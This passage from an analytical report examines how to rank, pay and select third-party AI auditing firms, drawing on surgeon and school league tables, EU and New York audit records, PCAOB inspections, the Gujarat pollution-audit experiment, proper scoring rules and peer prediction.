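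If the insurer had verified only 80 randomly chosen checks, and the firms had found 16, 14 and 12 of the 20 real problems in those checks, A's chance of being best would be about 72%. That is too low to announce that A is the best firm, but an insurer that has to hire one of them should still hire A. A public ranking needs stronger evidence than a private choice because it can damage a firm's business.

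Goldstein and Spiegelhalter simulated ranks in this way for the 17 surgeons. They could confidently place only five surgeons in the top or bottom half of the list, and only two after shrinkage. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate, but it also moves them closer together, which makes the ranks less certain. Critics had pointed out that 46% of New York's surgeons moved from one half of the state's list to the other in one year, and blamed this movement on the adjustment for patients' risks. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when people perform about equally well.

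### Tiers instead of places

Grouping firms into tiers avoids claiming an order that the evidence can't support. The obvious rule is to put two firms in the same tier if the data can't separate them. A chart can show which firms can't be separated if its intervals are narrower than usual, so that two firms differ at the 95% level only if their intervals don't overlap. For equally precise estimates, each interval should extend 1.39 (1.96/√2) standard errors either way. The intervals are then 74–86% for A, 64–76% for B and 53–67% for C.

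A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, but A's and C's are well apart. The rule would therefore put B in the same tier as both A and C, while keeping A and C separate. With many firms, chance would also create some false divisions. Among ten equally good firms, about two of the 45 pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level.

A fixed standard works better. The insurer could announce in advance that a firm belongs in the upper tier if there is at least a 90% chance that its sensitivity exceeds 60%, and in the lower tier if that chance is 10% or less. A and B would both reach the upper tier, with chances above 98%. C's chance is about even, so the insurer would list it as undecided. The choice of standard still matters, since B would also be undecided if the required sensitivity were 65%. But each firm's tier would depend on its own results, so a new competitor couldn't lower it.

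Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimate that about two thirds of all pairs among 325 English schools and colleges would be impossible to separate, even after adjusting for pupils' earlier exam results. They suggest using rankings to pick out institutions at the extremes for closer study. For auditing firms, this could mean using the next round's verified checks on a firm that seems unusually weak before telling anyone to avoid it.

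### When firms have different clients

In the examples so far, every firm has examined the same systems. But most real records come from firms that worked for different clients, and some clients' problems are harder to find. New York State had the same difficulty comparing surgeons, because some treated sicker patients. It adjusted for this by dividing each surgeon's death rate by the rate expected for those patients, then multiplying by the state's average death rate. One surgeon lost 2.11% of patients and another 1.57%, so the second looked better. But their expected rates were 4.11% and 2.50%, which made their adjusted rates 1.54% and 1.88% and put the first surgeon ahead.

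Nobody has a table of expected miss rates for AI systems, but the organiser can estimate the difficulty of each client from firms that worked for more than one. Educational testers do something similar with the many-facet Rasch model, which lets them compare examiners who marked different candidates. In a simple version for audits,

log(chance of finding a problem / chance of missing it) = firm's skill − client's difficulty.

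The ratio in brackets is the odds. "Many-facet" means that the organiser can add further terms, such as one for each type of check. In this invented example, A and B have no client in common, but C audited both:

| | Easy client | Hard client |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | not audited | 53% of problems found |
| Firm B | 70% of problems found | not audited |
| Firm C | 60% of problems found | 30% of problems found |

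C's odds of finding a problem were 1.5 at the easy client (60/40) and 0.43 at the hard one (30/70), so the odds were 3.5 times as high at the easy client. A's odds at the hard client were 1.14. Multiplying by 3.5 gives 4, which means A would probably have found 80% of the problems at the easy client. A is therefore better than B, although its raw score is 17 percentage points lower.

The comparison works only if a chain of shared clients connects the firms. Without C, the organiser could raise A's skill and the hard client's difficulty by the same amount and the model would predict the same results. Rotating designs like the one described earlier create these chains deliberately. But a comparison that relies on a single link is imprecise. If each client had 20 real problems, having to estimate the difference in difficulty from C's results would roughly double the variance of the comparison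 between A and B.

The model also assumes that a firm's advantage is the same at every client. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe schools where this assumption fails because one does better with strong pupils and another with weak ones. A firm that is excellent on cybersecurity and poor on bias would need two ratings. The organiser should also avoid letting firms report how difficult their own clients were. In the New York State programme that produced these adjusted death rates, reporting that a patient had congestive heart failure raised the expected death rate. After the programme was introduced, the share of patients reported to have the condition rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

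Finally, the model measures skill only if the organiser knows which problems are real. Given only the firms' flags, it estimates how readily each firm flags problems. This is like measuring how severely an examiner marks, which doesn't show whether the marks are accurate.

The organiser can also compare firms using clients that switched from one to another, since both firms examined the same company. But the company may have fixed problems between the two audits, so the organiser should compare the change in its results with changes at clients that kept their firm. The organiser should also ask why the client switched, because a developer that leaves a firm after a critical report is quite likely to pick a gentler one.

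### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside firm every year to audit their compliance. The firms answer the same legal questions and the platforms publish the reports, so these audits seem to be the best existing record for trying out a ranking. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* names the other two auditors as FTI Consulting, for X, and Holistic AI, for Wikipedia.

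FTI looks like the strictest firm, but it may have had worse clients. In the first round, it was the only firm to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, December 2026) reported that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed and then failed to produce it, and Pornhub refuses to verify users' ages across its site. No second firm audited either platform in the same year, so nobody can separate FTI's strictness from its clients' conduct.

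X then replaced FTI with BDO, so two firms have audited the same client. Albert explains that BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance tells auditors to withhold many opinions on matters the European Commission is already investigating. FTI had ignored this guidance, but BDO followed it and gave no conclusion on some of the duties FTI had criticised. The comparison therefore shows a difference in policy and almost nothing about skill. Of the 19 services, only AliExpress also changed firms, so a model has very little overlap between firms to use.

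Opinions can also change a lot when the firm stays the same. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that Wikipedia went from being the only platform with no negative opinions to having the largest share of them. By Albert's count, Wikipedia hadn't changed firms. KPMG's method may explain part of the jump, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article. Across all platforms, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, so a ranking would also need to account for the year. KPMG's counts are useful, though it sells these audits itself.

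The firms also mean different things by the same opinion. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's audit of TikTok. One duty they covered was to let users change how the platform recommends content. At YouTube, EY reported inspecting recommendations before and after someone changed the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, it reported checking that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the audit period.

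Solarova and colleagues found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms got positive ones despite comparable difficulties. Counting a firm's negative or positive opinions therefore wouldn't measure its accuracy. Ranking by negative opinions could reward firms that demand more proof, and ranking by positive opinions could punish firms for being candid.

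In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared eight audits of another duty, which requires platforms to let influencers label paid content. EY did five, and Deloitte, KPMG and FTI did one each. The firms concluded in all eight that the platform complied, but their opinions on Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube were "positive with comments", meaning that they also recommended improvements. This difference is hard to use in a ranking. EY told Facebook to keep a list of every place where paid content can appear, and Annabell found it unclear why similarly complex platforms didn't get the same advice. The auditors' checks also varied a great deal. Every auditor questioned the platform's staff, but only two of the eight audits included a check of whether the labels had been translated, and Deloitte's only stated sample was one video. In its report on Pinterest, EY didn't mention the label that Pinterest tells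 influencers to use. An expert could investigate that omission, and specific discrepancies like it seem a better starting point for scoring firms than their overall opinions.

The Commission's decisions may eventually provide some correct answers to check audits against. It has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. That decision might have tested the judgement of KPMG, which audited AliExpress in the first round, but KPMG had declined to give an opinion on how the platform managed its risks.

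### New York's hiring tools

New York City's law on AI hiring tools has produced many published audits, but these are even harder to use. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 bias audits for *Auditing the Audits*. The city kept no public collection, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A ranking based on the audits still online would leave out any that had disappeared.

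The audits report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects applicants from one group divided by its highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.84. A common American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination, although the city's law sets no pass mark. The ratio measures the tool, so ranking auditing firms by the ratios they report would rank their clients' tools.

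How the firms handle missing data might show their skill. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If they were all women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women and the ratio drops to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that allowing for missing data in this way could often push a tool's ratio below 0.80. An organiser could check whether each firm reported the missing data and explained what they might hide.

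There has been one useful second review of the same cases, but it tested the city rather than the auditing firms. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues. Even if only eight of these are real and the department's finding is one of them, the department found one in eight. Client mix can't explain the gap, because both reviewers had the same cases. A stricter reading of the law might explain part of it, but measuring how much would require investigating the 17 issues.

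### What inspections reveal about financial auditors

Financial auditing has the closest thing to an official record of auditors' quality. Every year, the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits. It counts an audit as deficient if the firm didn't gather enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. In the 2025 inspections, it found 3 of 64 Deloitte audits deficient (PCAOB, 2026) and 8 of 64 KPMG audits (PCAOB, 2026).

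KPMG's rate of 12.5% is more than twice Deloitte's 4.7%, but both rates come from small samples. The 95% interval is about 6–23% for KPMG and 2–13% for Deloitte, and the difference of 7.8 percentage points has a standard error of 4.9. If those were the true rates, inspectors would need to review about 200 audits from each firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Larger gaps are easier to establish. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports rates of 34% for BDO USA and 33% for Grant Thornton, against a combined 8% for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Two dozen inspections of a firm would usually be enough to separate 33% from 8%. The inspection results therefore seem to support two tiers, but not an order within the Big Four. The gap between the tiers may partly reflect different clients. The PCAOB also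 chooses many audits for inspection because it considers them risky, so the rates don't describe a firm's average audit.

The PCAOB warns that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts contain a material error. A firm can do too little work and still reach the right conclusion, or do plenty and miss a fraud. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The center represents the audit industry and has an interest in saying so, but it is right. An equivalent score for AI auditing firms would be worth having, as long as buyers didn't mistake it for a measure of sensitivity.

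Comparisons across years are riskier still. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions a sudden fall in the Big Four's combined deficiency rate, from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, but even that was lower than any of their rates the year before. The firms may have improved, but Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the regulator also had a mostly new board and inspection programme. The deficiency rates alone can't show whether the fall came from changes in the firms or in how they were inspected. An organiser that changes its expert panel between rounds should therefore have the new panel re-examine some of the old panel's cases, without seeing the earlier answers, before comparing scores across years.

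## Choosing who selects and pays the auditors

A firm's record also depends on who hired it. In most audit markets, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, so a firm that reports fewer problems may win more work. AI auditing mostly works this way too, although Brundage and colleagues note that philanthropy covers part of the cost. Publishing a ranking changes what developers know when they choose a firm, which could weaken or strengthen the incentive to report fewer problems.

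### How a developer's choice rewards leniency

A developer can influence the auditing firm it hires without offering a bribe. The firm may lose next year's contract if it reports a serious flaw, and may keep it by interpreting borderline evidence in the developer's favor. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still consider that result when deciding whether to rehire the firm. The developer also controls access to its next model, which puts pressure even on firms that take no money from it.

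Other professions worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a limit would work for frontier AI, because there are so few clients. A firm that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get 17% of its income from each.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to an emissions station that fails their car. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors went easier on companies they had inspected before. Forcing clients to change auditors has had mixed results, because a new auditor brings a fresh eye but has to learn the business.

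Early audits of AI hiring tools had similar problems. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, controlled the scope of its own audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Outsiders had little way to check the findings, which may still have been correct.

Auditors can have ties to AI companies besides funding. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, yet *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the established evaluators as too close to the top companies. Two cases illustrate such ties, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding. One lead investigator of an OpenAI incident is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Bak-Coleman points to an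 assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job at the company. The disclosure form recorded "No" for simultaneous employment because the question covered only current jobs.

A public ranking could help a developer find a lenient auditor. In the insurer's comparison, Firm A raises 110 flags and Firm C raises 90, so a developer that wants a short report can choose from the bottom of the ranking and hire C. In Illinois, the developer would face no penalty for this choice as long as C met the law's test of competence.

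The ranking discourages this only if whoever relies on the audit also looks up the auditor. Suppose the developer fixes every real problem that its auditor flags. A's audit leaves 20 problems and C's leaves 40. If the insurer expects each remaining problem to cost it $50,000 in claims, it should charge C's client $1 million more. Most developers would presumably prefer A. So the organiser should publish who audited whom next to the ranking, and the insurer should set its premiums accordingly.

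### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who picks and pays auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit, and many hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

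Regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

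Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and, with the regulator's help, changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The typical backcheck came ten days after the audit visit.
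- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more, though average pay stayed the same.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit. In the backchecks, only 56% were, so about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

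The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since 39% of the dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

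### The same auditors under two systems

Many firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen it. The gap across all firms was 15 points, so better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain the result.

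This also counts against the idea that better pay just gave firms the means to do better work, since the extra money would have helped them at both kinds of plant. The evidence is weaker for the smaller set of readings that the colleges had repeated, where the within-firm improvement was similar in size but chance could explain it (p = 0.12).

The insurer's comparison measures how firms behave when the insurer picks and pays them. A firm could rank first in it and still be lenient with a developer that hires it directly, so the organiser also needs to backcheck some of the firms' ordinary audits.

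### Why nobody can say which part worked

The researchers introduced the new rules together because 473 plants were too few to test each rule separately, and because they expected the rules to depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. If the fee hadn't covered the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still have had a reason to skip the work.

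Some separate evidence supports the accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as the accuracy pay began. But all the assigned auditors started receiving this pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. An organiser that copies only the central pool, and still lets developers choose their auditors, can't count on getting the Gujarat results.

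The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimate its benefits at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive" and warn that auditors and backcheckers might have started to collude if the scheme had run longer than two years.

### How far AI audits resemble pollution readings

An exploit is like a pollution reading in that another team can repeat the test. But Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and had reasons not to report it, whereas an AI auditing firm can be honest and still miss a flaw. Better incentives will stop the firm from hiding what it finds and may make it work harder, but they won't give it skills it lacks. If the backcheckers miss the same flaw, paying for accuracy would reward the firm for its mistake.

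Random assignment is also harder when there are few developers and auditing firms specialise. A simple lottery might send a firm that studies hiring bias to test a model for biological weapons risks, so the organiser should draw lots only among firms qualified for each kind of check. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning a client's business is expensive, and this surely applies to frontier developers.

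Assigning auditors by lot would also help in ranking them. If the auditors of Europe's largest platforms had been assigned by lot, FTI could have had worse clients than its rivals only by chance, and over enough audits such differences would even out.

### Who could choose and pay instead

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms, collect an opt-in fee from the industry and assign firms to audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar fund run by an independent non-profit. To reproduce the Gujarat results, an organiser would also have to add backchecks.

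Critics object that the industry would still pay the auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings, where companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. That system lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. But those companies could also choose their agency, and a clearinghouse that assigns auditors would not give AI companies that choice.

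The industry might still gain influence over the clearinghouse's board. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, guards against this by requiring public governors to outnumber industry ones, although public governors can also develop conflicts. If the clearinghouse had early access to every lab's models, it would also be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce that risk by handling only assignments, fees and scores, and leaving the models with the developers.

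The opt-in fee looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave. Insurers and government buyers could discourage this by accepting only audits arranged through the plan.

Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" could let developers keep choosing their auditors but make leniency riskier for those auditors. As one way to inspect auditors, they suggest having a separate firm repeat an audit with equivalent access. These duplicate audits would also provide data for a ranking. There is some evidence that inspection works. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it wasn't allowed to inspect.

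An oversight body can lose its political support, however. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* describes a fight over dismantling the PCAOB, followed by calls to overhaul its routine inspections. To make an AI version less vulnerable, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board whose members more than one government can appoint and remove. That would protect it from any single government but might make it slow. Insurers can make repeat audits a condition of their policies now, without waiting for such a body.

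Governments could also do the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the work where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout, while private auditors check the security of radio devices and the public body only oversees them. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies run the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that look inside the model, and that private firms handle most other audits. The study does not assess how well the existing arrangements work.

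The difficulty is finding the staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds, as in nuclear safety. That seems achievable for a rich country, since the UK's AI Security Institute already reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But more government inspection isn't enough by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report on Gujarat, describes a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution didn't fall significantly. Scarce public experts may be better used to backcheck private audits, as the engineering colleges did.

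Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals" for auditors, but acknowledge having little evidence on how such payment models perform. Duflo and colleagues mention a study that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

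If insurers pay for audits, they have little reason to look into the worst disasters, because their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers could therefore pay for audits of ordinary failures, while a public body paid for audits of catastrophic ones. If customers pay instead, each would rather leave the bill to another customer. A small charge on every large contract would solve this problem.

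Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a more market-based plan. The government would set safety standards, licensed private organisations would compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers could opt in to earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. But if developers choose their verifiers, competition could again reward leniency. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Ranking the verifiers would help, especially if those that scored badly on backchecks lost their licences.

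### A contract for the comparison

Most of these proposals need new institutions or laws, but the insurer can put many of the same protections into a contract with the developer and the firms. Some of the terms can come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The contract should cover at least the following:

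- Scope: The contract names the frozen version of the system, lists the checks, defines a failure for each and fixes the rule for unanswered ones.
- Access: Every firm gets the same access. The AI Evaluator Forum letter sets the level at that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, except for customers' data.
- Right to publish: The insurer publishes the scores, the method and a list of the firms it invited, on a date fixed in advance. Firms and the developer get two weeks to correct factual errors but have no veto. The developer may redact sensitive details of its system for a limited time, but not the firms' scores.
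- Conflicts: Everyone on the audit team discloses jobs, job talks, consulting, investments and close family ties involving the developer or its competitors. The journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months, which seems a sensible period here too.
- Confidentiality: The firms protect model details, personal data and dangerous findings, but may disclose that the audit took place and on what terms. The developer agrees not to keep the test questions or train its models on them.
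- Payment and retaliation: Fees don't depend on what a firm finds. The developer may not sue a firm or cut off its access over a finding made in good faith.

The conflicts clause has to mention competitors because AI companies invest in the same small group of firms. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

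### What it might cost

AI audit contracts are usually confidential, so every price in this budget is an assumption. A firm charges $1,000 per check. An expert costs $2,000 a day and takes two days to verify a check. The insurer verifies 106 checks, as in the earlier sampling plan, and each firm repeats 40 of its own checks.

| | Calculation | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 400 × $1,000 | $400,000 | 19% |
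| Two duplicate audits | 800 × $1,000 | $800,000 | 38% |
| Repeated checks | 3 × 40 × $1,000 | $120,000 | 6% |
| Verification | 106 × $4,000 | $424,000 | 20% |
| Developer's staff and secure access | assumed | $150,000 | 7% |
| Organiser's staff, lawyers and analysis | assumed | $200,000 | 10% |
| Total | | $2,094,000 | 100% |

The developer needs the first audit anyway, so the comparison itself costs about $1.7 million. If the six companies in the White House accord split that equally, each would pay about $280,000. That would be less than 0.06% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold.

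Verifying all 145 disputed checks, instead of the sample of 106, would cost another $156,000. This is probably worth paying if the main aim is to rank the three firms.

A comparison would need about 1,160 checks to have an 80% chance of confirming that A finds more problems than B. At the same prices, three audits of that size would cost $3.5 million, and verifying the disputes would cost another $1.7 million. An insurer choosing a firm for itself shouldn't pay this much. With 400 checks and every dispute verified, it has only about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that B finds more. That mistake would leave 10 more problems in place per audit, at $50,000 each, so the expected loss is about $25,000 per audit. The larger comparison would cost about $3.4 million more, and the insurer would need well over 100 audits to recover that. A clearinghouse has a better reason to pay for it because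 its ranking affects the whole market.

### When a firm declines

Firms that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay out of the ranking. Charging an entry fee would discourage them further, so the insurer or a central pool should pay firms for their time. The insurer can't force firms to take part, but it can refuse to rely on audits by those that don't. It should list a firm that declines as "invited, did not take part" rather than rank it last, because the firm may be busy.

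If C declines, its $440,000 should go to the next firm on a reserve list. If there is no other firm, the insurer can spend the money on verification. A and B disagree on only about 92 checks, so the insurer could settle all of them for $368,000 and compare the two firms without a third.

The insurer can also learn something about C by backchecking its ordinary audits, if the developers' policies allow it. Backchecking 40 of C's verdicts would cost $160,000 at the assumed price for experts. The insurer or the pool should cover this, because the firms that took part shouldn't have to pay for the one that didn't.

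## Tying pay to accuracy when few answers can be checked

A flat fee pays a firm the same whether it works hard or guesses. The insurer can instead make part of the fee depend on accuracy, as the Gujarat reformers did with their bonus for readings close to the backchecks. This still follows the rule that fees don't depend on findings, as long as the insurer rewards correct clean verdicts as well as correct flags. But the insurer will know the correct answer to only a fraction q of the checks.

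### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose each firm states a probability that a check hides a problem, instead of just yes or no. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, explains that proper scoring rules score such beliefs against what turns out to be true. "Proper" means that people get their best average score by stating what they really believe. One such rule, which Brier published in 1950, is

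Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a real problem and 0 for a sound check. Lower scores are better. If a firm believes the probability is p but states r, it expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The firm can't change the last term by misreporting, and the first is smallest when r equals p, so the firm does best by reporting honestly. Other plausible rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a firm that believed the probability was 30% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying zero, so it would hide its doubts and say zero.

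The Brier score also rewards firms for doing the work. A firm that knows the prevalence can state 25% for every check without doing any work, and will score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 on average. If Firm A does the work, 80 of the 110 checks it flags have a problem (73%), as do 20 of the 290 it doesn't flag (7%). Stating those two probabilities gives it an average score of 0.101, an improvement of 0.086.

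Suppose that doing a check properly costs a firm $800, and that the insurer pays a bonus rate b times the improvement over 0.1875 on each verified check. Working is worthwhile if

q × b × average improvement ≥ $800.

With 80 of the 400 checks verified at random, q is 0.2, and the rates needed are:

| | Average Brier score | Improvement from working | Bonus rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.101 | 0.086 | $46,300 |
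| Firm B | 0.120 | 0.068 | $59,300 |
| Firm C | 0.137 | 0.050 | $79,400 |

The weaker firms need a higher rate because their work improves their forecasts less. At a rate of $46,300, A's bonus would average only $800 per check, so the insurer could cut the flat part of the $1,000 fee to $200 and A would still expect $1,000.

But A would carry a lot of risk. One missed problem among the verified checks would cost it about $31,000. Its total bonus would average $320,000, but would typically differ from that by $92,000 through chance alone. If the insurer verified only 20 checks, the rate would have to be four times as high and the typical difference would double. A small firm might reasonably refuse such a contract.

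In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also note that harsh enough punishments can motivate effort even when few answers are checked, but that most real payments can't fall below zero. They favour a tournament, in which workers receive fixed prizes according to their rank. In their example with two workers, measurement error as large as the natural variation in quality raises the necessary prize by about 41%. A tournament would cap the insurer's costs, but Firm C might stop trying if it expected to always finish last.

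The insurer should choose at random which checks to verify, or weight the scores as in the earlier sampling plan. Otherwise a firm could state a low probability to make verification less likely.

The insurer can also use these probabilities to decide which checks to act on. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it should act on any check with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of hiding a problem. A's unflagged checks fall below that level, but C's have a 13% chance, so the insurer shouldn't rely on a clean verdict from C.

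### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays a firm according to how its answers relate to another firm's, without verifying them. The simplest version pays for every match. In the running example, A and C agree on 75.5% of checks, but C leaves 77.5% of checks unflagged, so A would earn more by doing no work and flagging nothing. Even when A finds an apparent problem, C flags the same check only 46% of the time, so A would earn more on average by not reporting it.

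Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected anyway. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) gives a small example. Two people both answer 1 on a shared task. On tasks they don't share, the first answers 0, and the second answers 0 once and 1 once. Their answers on the unshared tasks match half the time, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had answered 1 to everything, each would have earned 1 − 1 = 0.

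For audits, the expected payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement. For firms A and B, it is 0.1575, twice the covariance of their flags. A firm that flags everything matches B 25% of the time, whether their answers come from the same check or different ones, so it earns nothing on average. A firm that flags nothing or flags at random also earns nothing on average.

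Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. But their model assumes that people who make no effort do no better than a coin toss and have no other information they could use to coordinate their answers. The basic correction is also suited to tasks of the same kind, although *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends the approach to tasks that differ.

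Shared errors are a more serious problem. If B and C use the same tool, their joint score rises from 0.1125 to 0.1925, although neither has become more accurate. Suppose the insurer pays each firm for its average score with the other two:

| | Independent errors | B and C share a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Firm B | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| Firm C | 0.122 | 0.162 |

The best firm earns the most when errors are independent, but the least with the shared tool. The tool also weakens B's incentive to improve, because B's average score would fall from 0.175 to 0.1575 if it dropped the tool and became as accurate as A, with independent errors. The more money depended on these scores, the more reason firms would have to buy the same tools.

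### Can peer pay make spot checks go further?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that verifying some checks and using peer prediction on the rest can be worse than spot checks alone, because people can agree about things that are easy to see but irrelevant. Students grading essays, for example, could all grade by length without reading them.

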